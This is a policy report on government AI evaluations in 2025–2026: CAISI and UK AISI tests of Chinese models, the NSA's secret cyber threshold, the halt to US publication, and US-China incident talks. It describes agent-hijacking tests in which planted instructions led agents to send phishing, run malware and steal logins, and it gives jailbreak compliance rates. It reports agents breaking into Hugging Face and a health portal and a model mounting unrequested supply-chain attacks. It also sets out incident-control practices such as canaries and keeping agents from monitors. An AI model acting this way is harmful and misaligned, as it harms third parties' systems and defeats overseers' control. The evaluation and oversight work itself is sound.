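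Successful joint testing would help most with unclassified tests. In 2024 the institutes resolved their disagreement by sharing their code and transcripts, which they often could not do with a classified test. If Japan's scores regularly matched Britain's on public hacking tasks, Japan would have some reason to trust a British score on secret ones, but it would still have to trust Britain's choice of tasks and its judgement of the answers.

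## Testing a rival's models and talking to the rival, 2025 to 2026

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, less than four months after Lutnick told it to assess "adversary" AI systems. By July 2026 it had reported on three more Chinese models and tested another jointly with UK AISI. A government that uses both American and Chinese AI has reason to be wary of these reports, because CAISI is also supposed to help American companies compete.

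A foreign institute can, however, check these tests of Chinese models more easily than most government tests, because the developers release the models as open-weight. Anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and run the models. To repeat the tests, the institute needs skilled staff and computers, but not the developer's permission.

### The DeepSeek report

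CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks to compare three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model tested, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

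The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking test, the tester plants malicious instructions meant to divert an agent from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

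Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests can't support that, because the only foreign models CAISI had tested came from one Chinese company. CAISI itself said, more mildly, that the shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and American national security. A health ministry could take the measurements seriously without following Lutnick's advice.

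The ministry would still need more than the headline figures. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 12% instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 5%, and the ministry might tolerate only the first. It might also want to know whether American models repeat misleading American narratives, which was not among the findings CAISI highlighted.

### Findings that helped the Chinese developers

CAISI's later reports included findings favourable to Chinese AI, so they were not simply advertisements for American AI. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 93.1% on one set of maths problems, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. The model was heavily censored in Chinese, where it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, but the figure was only 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. A Spanish-speaking government would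 learn from this that censorship was a small problem for its own users.

The summary of that report is less generous than the scores. CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematical reasoning. Yet the model's largest gains over V3.1 were in those two fields, including a rise from 36.7% to 50.5% on one of the two hacking benchmarks. (On the other it did not improve at all.)

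In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro was cheaper to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In July it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model from another Chinese company. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also withstood automatically generated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American models. Its safeguards against misuse were mixed. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused to develop working exploits (attacks on specific software flaws) when the request did not sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

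These findings make CAISI more believable, since a tester that only wanted to help American exports would have played them down. But CAISI's choice of comparisons could still favour American models.

### How the choice of comparison changes the answer

Cost is the clearest example. CAISI compared V4 Pro with the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI compared it with Anthropic's older Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking skills. On tasks that both models solved reliably, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times V4 Pro's $0.28. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a ministry would get a very different idea of what it could save depending on which one it saw.

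The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but on CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It roughly equalled or beat Opus 4.6 on public science and maths questions, but did badly on tests that developers could not easily have trained on. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60%.

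DeepSeek could object that outsiders cannot inspect a private test, but CAISI has a fairly good answer. It committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test to show that it was running the model properly. One of its non-public tests, of abstract reasoning, came from the ARC Prize Foundation, and V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 on that test too, by 46% to 63%. Committing in advance stops a tester from dropping inconvenient results, but the tester can still choose the kinds of task at which American models are strong.

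CAISI then combines the benchmarks into a single score, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a given task half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

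The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 in maths and behind it in software, so its score of 800 averages quite different skills. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, which is reasonable for a general ranking but not for a government worried only about hacking.

CAISI also tested American models in two configurations, which is a less obvious problem. According to the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the leading American models to measure their capabilities, so that refusals would not lower their scores. To measure their security, it used the public versions with that layer on. The Chinese models had no outer layer in the security tests, since a user who downloads the weights would not get one. Each choice makes sense, but together they show the American models at their most capable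 and at their best protected, a combination that an ordinary customer cannot buy in one product. Customers might find the public version less useful for legitimate security work than the capability scores suggest.

### Do the British and American measurements agree?

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. This estimate is not directly comparable with CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 Pro, because the two institutes measured different things.

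In the table, a lag is the time between the release of an American model and the release of the Chinese model that matched it. For GLM-5.2, the lags in CAISI's rows are calculated from the release dates CAISI gives.

| Chinese model | Institute | What it measured | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
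| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Long attack on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI | Long attack on a simulated network | Weaker than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

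Where the institutes measured nearly the same thing, they agreed that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were level with Opus 4.6's. UK AISI's result is a useful check on CAISI's because the two institutes used different tasks and the British government has not asked UK AISI to defend American companies. It is not a completely independent check, because both institutes use the British testing software and have worked together since 2024.

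UK AISI's headline gap of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but it fits V4 Pro only on the short tasks. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in hacking even when it came out. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be smaller.

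Other British estimates from the period are similar. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, gave an estimate of five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on external data.

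A lag in months can understate the gap in ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that UK AISI had seen. Both appeared in April 2026, after the models that GLM-5.2 matched. On ExploitBench, a public test of exploit development, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. UK AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

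A third state could reasonably act on the shared finding about GLM-5.2's hacking skills without repeating the tests, for example by telling its hospitals to fix known software flaws sooner. CAISI's overall ranking and its findings on cost and censorship have less support from a second institute, so a government choosing a model to buy would do better to run a few tests on its own tasks.

### A joint test of Kimi K3

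In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI together tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, in time to warn defenders before anyone could download the model.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The attack on the simulated network had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models between steps 28 and 29.

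Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

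GLM-5.2 scored 24%, compared with the 21.4% that CAISI had published for the same model and benchmark six days earlier. The institutes did not explain the difference, which is too small to change the ranking.

In 2024 each institute signed its own findings on Claude and o1, but for Kimi K3 they issued joint findings on offensive hacking, a weapons-relevant subject. Both institutes had been renamed more than a year earlier, so the security turn had not stopped them from testing together. A Chinese model was probably an easy subject for a joint test, because both governments worried about it and neither had to protect an American developer's secrets. The test is therefore weak evidence of how freely they shared results on unreleased American models.

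### Talking to China

CAISI tests Chinese models without working with the Chinese government, and China is not in the Network. Washington and Beijing began discussing AI through a separate channel, their trade officials. The first dialogue took place during a round of trade talks in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, names Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the leaders.

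Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports. The two governments' official texts, included in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention tests. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

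Warning a rival about an incident requires much less trust than sharing a test result. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from an exercise and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. American officials could tell Beijing when it happened and which systems the agent had reached, and the hospital could check its own logs within hours, without knowing how anyone had tested the model. If the officials instead shared a test result showing that an unreleased model could break into hospitals, Beijing would need the tasks, the settings and the state of the safeguards to judge the claim. Those details would also reveal to a competitor what the model could do and how to get around its safeguards.

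OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Australia later reported that one had entered a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that unauthorised access by an agent would be a likely reason to use the planned US-China channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He suggested that technical staff might work through existing AI safety institutions, which could give CAISI or its successor a role in the channel.

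By mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. With no agreed threshold, either side might also decide that its own incident was not serious enough to report.

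Bessent also wanted the dialogue to cover testing, and said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not list this subject. Even if Beijing agreed, the two countries would share methods, not results. They could start without giving away many secrets, because Inspect, Cybench and ExploitBench are already public.

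Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. UDN gives 27 November as the date for the next round of the AI dialogue.

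The two governments also want different things from international cooperation. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Direct talks suit both governments for now, because neither has to accept an outside body's rules or the other's judgement of a model.

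## The US classifies its cyber thresholds and stops publishing results, June to November 2026

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced agreements that allowed classified testing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put the NSA in charge of deciding which AI models are exceptionally capable at hacking, using a secret test and threshold. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Other governments would not see how the United States reached its main judgement on a model's hacking ability, and they might also lose the public reports they had been reading.

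### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Trump gave the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with a deadline of 60 days. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also requires them to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although the centre had been testing models for hacking skills since 2024.

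The agencies begin by building a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process does not cover biological, chemical or nuclear capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave real help with a pathogen would fall outside it.

The NSA director sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Pentagon. The order contains no number and no public definition. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the missing definition among the matters Congress might examine. The agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

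The agencies also design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

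Thirty days would be enough for the first stages of UK AISI's approach, which take two to four weeks including manual follow-up, but hardly enough for an uplift study as well. A developer could also offer less time, since the period is "up to" thirty days.

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to covered models. The order has no criteria for choosing among them.

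Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new AI models. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The limit applies only to section 3 and does not stop the government from using other powers. Later in June, the administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, and developers deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme would have known about them.

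The White House reportedly finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. But it did not tell the public what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Under section 3, foreign governments and institutes do not help build the benchmark, consult with the agencies or receive the assessments. But the order doesn't forbid sharing. It leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so the NSA can still pass a finding to GCHQ through the channels they have used for decades.

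UK AISI could in theory become a trusted partner, since no public rule excludes it, but the US government could still have the model up to 30 days before UK AISI did. By the autumn, American officials had asked developers to withhold new models from British testers.

### What an ally can infer when the score and threshold are secret

If the US government announces that a new model is covered and tells its allies nothing else, an allied institute knows that the model scored above some threshold on some hacking test. That is a good reason to test the model soon, and perhaps to tell hospitals to install security updates faster.

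The institute would not know by how much the model had passed the threshold, how many attempts it had been given, or whether the testers had switched off its safeguards. It could not tell which defences to strengthen, because a model that is good at finding flaws in web browsers calls for different defences from one that can move through a company's network. If the model then got an unremarkable score on the institute's own tests, the institute could not tell whether the NSA had used harder tasks, drawn out the model's abilities better or set a low threshold.

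An ally can learn even less from silence, because the order does not require anyone to announce a designation. An unmentioned model may be below the threshold, or its developer may never have submitted it. The NSA may also still be testing it, or may have designated it and told only the developer.

A hypothetical example shows how little an ally might learn from the US government's silence about a model. Suppose the ally thinks that 30% of new American models exceed the threshold, that developers submit 80% of those, and that the government announces half of its designations. The government would then announce designations for 12% of all new models (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5). Of the 88% it did not announce, 18 percentage points would be models above the threshold. Silence about a model would therefore lower the ally's estimate of the chance that it exceeds the threshold only from 30% to about 20%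 (18/88). If every developer took part and the government announced every designation, silence would lower that estimate to zero.

An ally with its own laboratory could try to estimate the threshold by testing models after their release. Suppose the NSA had designated two models that score 60% and 75% on a British hacking test, and had cleared two that score 40% and 55%. If both countries' tests rank models in the same order, the American threshold corresponds to a British score between 55% and 60%. But the ally would probably not know which models the NSA had cleared, so it could conclude only that the threshold is no higher than 60%.

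The NSA can also change the threshold without telling anyone. If the number of covered models rose from one to four in a year, an ally could not tell whether models had become more dangerous or the NSA had lowered the threshold.

The NSA has a reason to hide the threshold as well as the test questions, because a developer who knew the threshold could try to keep a model just below it. That is a poor reason to exclude allies, who have no model to sell. Developers have more to gain from knowing the threshold, yet they are among those allowed to see the assessments.

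Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

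The research centres would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which funds them and includes the NSA. An allied government would gain some assurance that a second team had checked for mistakes, though it still could not check for itself. The published criteria might help it more, because a foreign institute could at least learn whether it qualified for early access.

### The instruction to stop publishing

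The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies.

The *Journal* linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI policy. The part of her reply that Gizmodo quotes does not address the instruction. The government has not published the instruction, so its exact scope is uncertain.

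Concern about misuse is a good reason to withhold some findings but a weaker one to stop all reports. The model evaluations CAISI had published under that name covered Chinese models that anyone could download, and they contained no instructions for attacks.

Rivalry between agencies may also have contributed. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. The newspaper described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Another possible reason, which no official is known to have given, is technical: if CAISI published hacking scores for the same models that the NSA was assessing, outsiders could use them to estimate the secret threshold.

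NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The institute had published its results by choice, so officials could halt publication without breaking a promise to the public.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within three weeks. In his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) supported the NSA's part in the work but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His reasons all concerned American companies and leadership, and he did not mention that allied governments also read the reports.

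Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), though Budd's letter shows that at least one senator had asked earlier. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its limits on access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. In the letter, which MeriTalk quotes, they warned that companies and governments abroad might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" American process could suddenly cut off their access. Their warning also applies to test results, because a government that cannot predict whether it will see the next American evaluation has to plan to do without it.

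### Chinese models were an exception

CAISI published two evaluations in the weeks after the reported halt, both of Chinese models. It completed the first, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026), on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The full report is 21 pages long (NIST, 2026). On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI released their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Either the instruction never covered Chinese models or officials relaxed it. Budd had asked for more reports of this kind, but there is no evidence that his letter changed anyone's mind.

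The reports still contained some information about American models. The GLM-5.2 report included an exploit development score for Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model that had helped to cause the concern. UK AISI and CAISI were vaguer about the American results in the text of the Kimi K3 assessment. They reported that four unnamed closed models had completed the simulated attack on a company network, and that the most capable had done so in six and seven of ten attempts.

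CAISI therefore published thorough reports on Chinese models and used American ones mainly for comparison. Its public evaluations had followed this pattern from the start, but the instruction made it harder to change. A health ministry choosing between an American and a Chinese model could read 21 pages about the Chinese one's weaknesses and nothing comparable about the American one, even if CAISI had tested both.

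### Three leaders, a third name and a line to the White House

The centre changed leaders twice between April and July. Collin Burns lost the directorship in April, within days of his appointment. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that this came after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months.

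A Commerce Department official said that Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while he looked for a permanent one. He was still doing both jobs in November.

CAISI was also losing influence. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, similar to the clearinghouse Trump had ordered in June. The Commerce Department took part, but CAISI was not on the list of participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

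By 16 October, CAISI had become CAISSI, the centre's third name, as part of a wider change of vocabulary. ExecutiveGov reports that Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September and ordered federal agencies to use the term in official communications. By 30 September, NIST had changed the title of its general page on AI, first published in 2017, to *Super intelligence*. The centre's 2025 renaming came with a new list of duties, but the 2026 one seems to have changed little except the name.

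On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton's office writes the rules for marking which intelligence foreigners may see. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, saw such appointments as a sign that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

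Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which the news agency did not name. Critics feared that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

CAISSI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's by the news agency's count, which leaves out the loan from the modernisation fund. CAISSI's budget had been the same for years, so it cannot explain why reports stopped in June.

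A change in the Commerce Department's rules made political interference easier. On 19 August, the department revised its scientific integrity policy to remove commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). The policy applies to all the department's agencies. Most of the criticism was about the census, but a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026) also listed NIST among the bodies whose data the public relies on.

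No known CAISSI finding has been changed for political reasons. But foreign governments now have more reason to ask for the logs and scores behind a finding, because they can rely less on the rules that used to protect the people who wrote it.

### The incident practices of October

CAISSI's most substantial publication of the autumn was a guide to what companies should do when AI agents get out of control. It issued this with the NSA and CISA on 16 October, after the summer's break-ins by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The guide lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. The National Law Review describes them in detail.

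The three agencies defined an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits or safeguards its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. The hijacked agents in CAISI's tests of DeepSeek would not count, because someone had planted instructions for them. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident.

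The practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting:

- **Prepare.** Give agents as little access as possible, assume that they will find and exploit mistakes in the setup, and make sure that staff can stop them quickly.
- **Detect.** Watch the model, its software and the network, keep agents away from the monitoring systems, and place "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent has escaped its limits.
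- **Respond.** Shut down the agent, pause similar ones, and keep the logs and model weights that investigators will need.
- **Recover.** Rebuild from a clean copy, then check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.
- **Report.** Tell the people whose systems the agent reached, meet any legal duties to report, and voluntarily send further details to CAISSI and the NSA.

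This is work on loss of control, a risk NIST does not name in the centre's mission text. In practice, the American security remit had widened to include it, which brought CAISI closer to UK AISI.

Foreign institutes can use the guide because they run similar agent tests. According to ExecutiveGov, the centre drew on its experience of testing frontier models securely, so some of what it learned in private reached other countries as advice. Foreign victims could also benefit. If an American company's agent broke into an Australian hospital, the company should share a timeline and transcripts with the hospital's security staff. The hospital might then learn more about the model's behaviour than the Australian government could from an American test.

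The voluntary reports would still go to two American agencies, and the practices the National Law Review describes do not include sharing reports with other governments. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents had no shared definition by mid-November. One would help, but China would first have to accept the American definition or agree with the US on another.

### Methods came out, but evaluations did not resume

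NIST also continued to publish methods. In August, it released a draft framework to help organisations design their own AI evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). On 24 November, it asked for comments on CAISSI's draft guidance about measuring uplift, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The Network had left uplift studies, which are among the slowest and most informative tests, out of its July guidance, so the draft could help other institutes with them.

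Some results came out through Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. On 28 October, it published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISSI about knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a dangerous use.

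A foreign reader can check at least some of this. With 600 questions, the 67% figure has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Nobody outside the NSA's process can calculate this margin for its classified benchmark. But the public results are Scale's, and the US government has not said what it concludes from them.

The table lists what the centre, its parent agency and their partners published after the reported halt.

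| Date in 2026 | Publication | Publisher | Results for particular models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Yes, mainly Chinese |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Yes, mainly Chinese |
| August | Draft evaluation framework | NIST | No |
| 16 October | Incident practices | CAISSI, NSA and CISA | No |
| 28 October | DualChem | Scale AI, with CAISSI | Yes, about 30 models |
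| 24 November | Draft guidance on uplift | CAISSI | No |

CAISSI does not appear to have published an evaluation of its own between the Kimi K3 assessment and late November, and neither it nor its predecessor, CAISI, has published one devoted to an American model. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That seems right for evaluations but is too broad, since the centre had issued the incident practices three weeks earlier.

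Private testers filled part of the gap. In October, the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to the model CAISI had assessed in July, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A ministry that had used CAISI's report to decide how quickly its hospitals should fix their software would have had to rely on a company's tests for GLM-5.3.

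## The dispute over British access to American models, September to November 2026

UK AISI kept publishing evaluations of American models throughout 2026, while its American counterpart published no evaluation devoted to an American model. In September, news broke that a White House office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. By mid-October the administration had reportedly dropped the request.

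### What UK AISI published in 2026

In April, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills worried officials in Washington. The model did somewhat better than earlier models on capture-the-flag exercises and much better on multi-step simulated attacks. UK AISI also reported that it could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The institute warned that this did not prove the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. The institute stopped each run at 100 million tokens and expected the model to do better with a higher limit.

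Almost immediately, on 15 April, ministers cited UK AISI's test in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) as a reason for companies to change how they protect themselves.

About two weeks later, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its attack simulations. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Other governments could conclude from this, without knowing any test questions, that restricting one company's product would not be enough.

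The institute also published estimates of how fast AI hacking ability was improving, measured by the length of hacking task that leading models complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports.

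On 28 September, four days after the access dispute became public, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without being asked to, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install.) In this case, the institute's dependence on American goodwill did not stop it from publishing an awkward finding.

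UK AISI left its biology findings out of both joint reports in 2024, but it released two biology studies on 26 October 2026. One tested whether removing dangerous material from training data makes openly available protein models safer, and the other tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Both concern safeguards and tools, so they do not show that the institute would now publish findings on how much a leading chatbot helps someone work with a pathogen.

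A security remit alone does not easily explain the American silence. UK AISI had such a remit and close links to GCHQ, and it still published detailed findings on the hacking skills of named American models.

### The June block on foreign nationals

The US government had already cut off foreign access to American models once that year. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. It issued the order under export control rules, which require companies to have a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. These rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national receives the technology inside the United States. The order therefore applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

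The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export-control powers on a model of this kind. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. It said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said officials had not given it detailed written support for their position.

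The Commerce Department lifted the block in two steps. In late June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June he told the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model, which ended the block after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a technology ends up with the wrong people. Anthropic had also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

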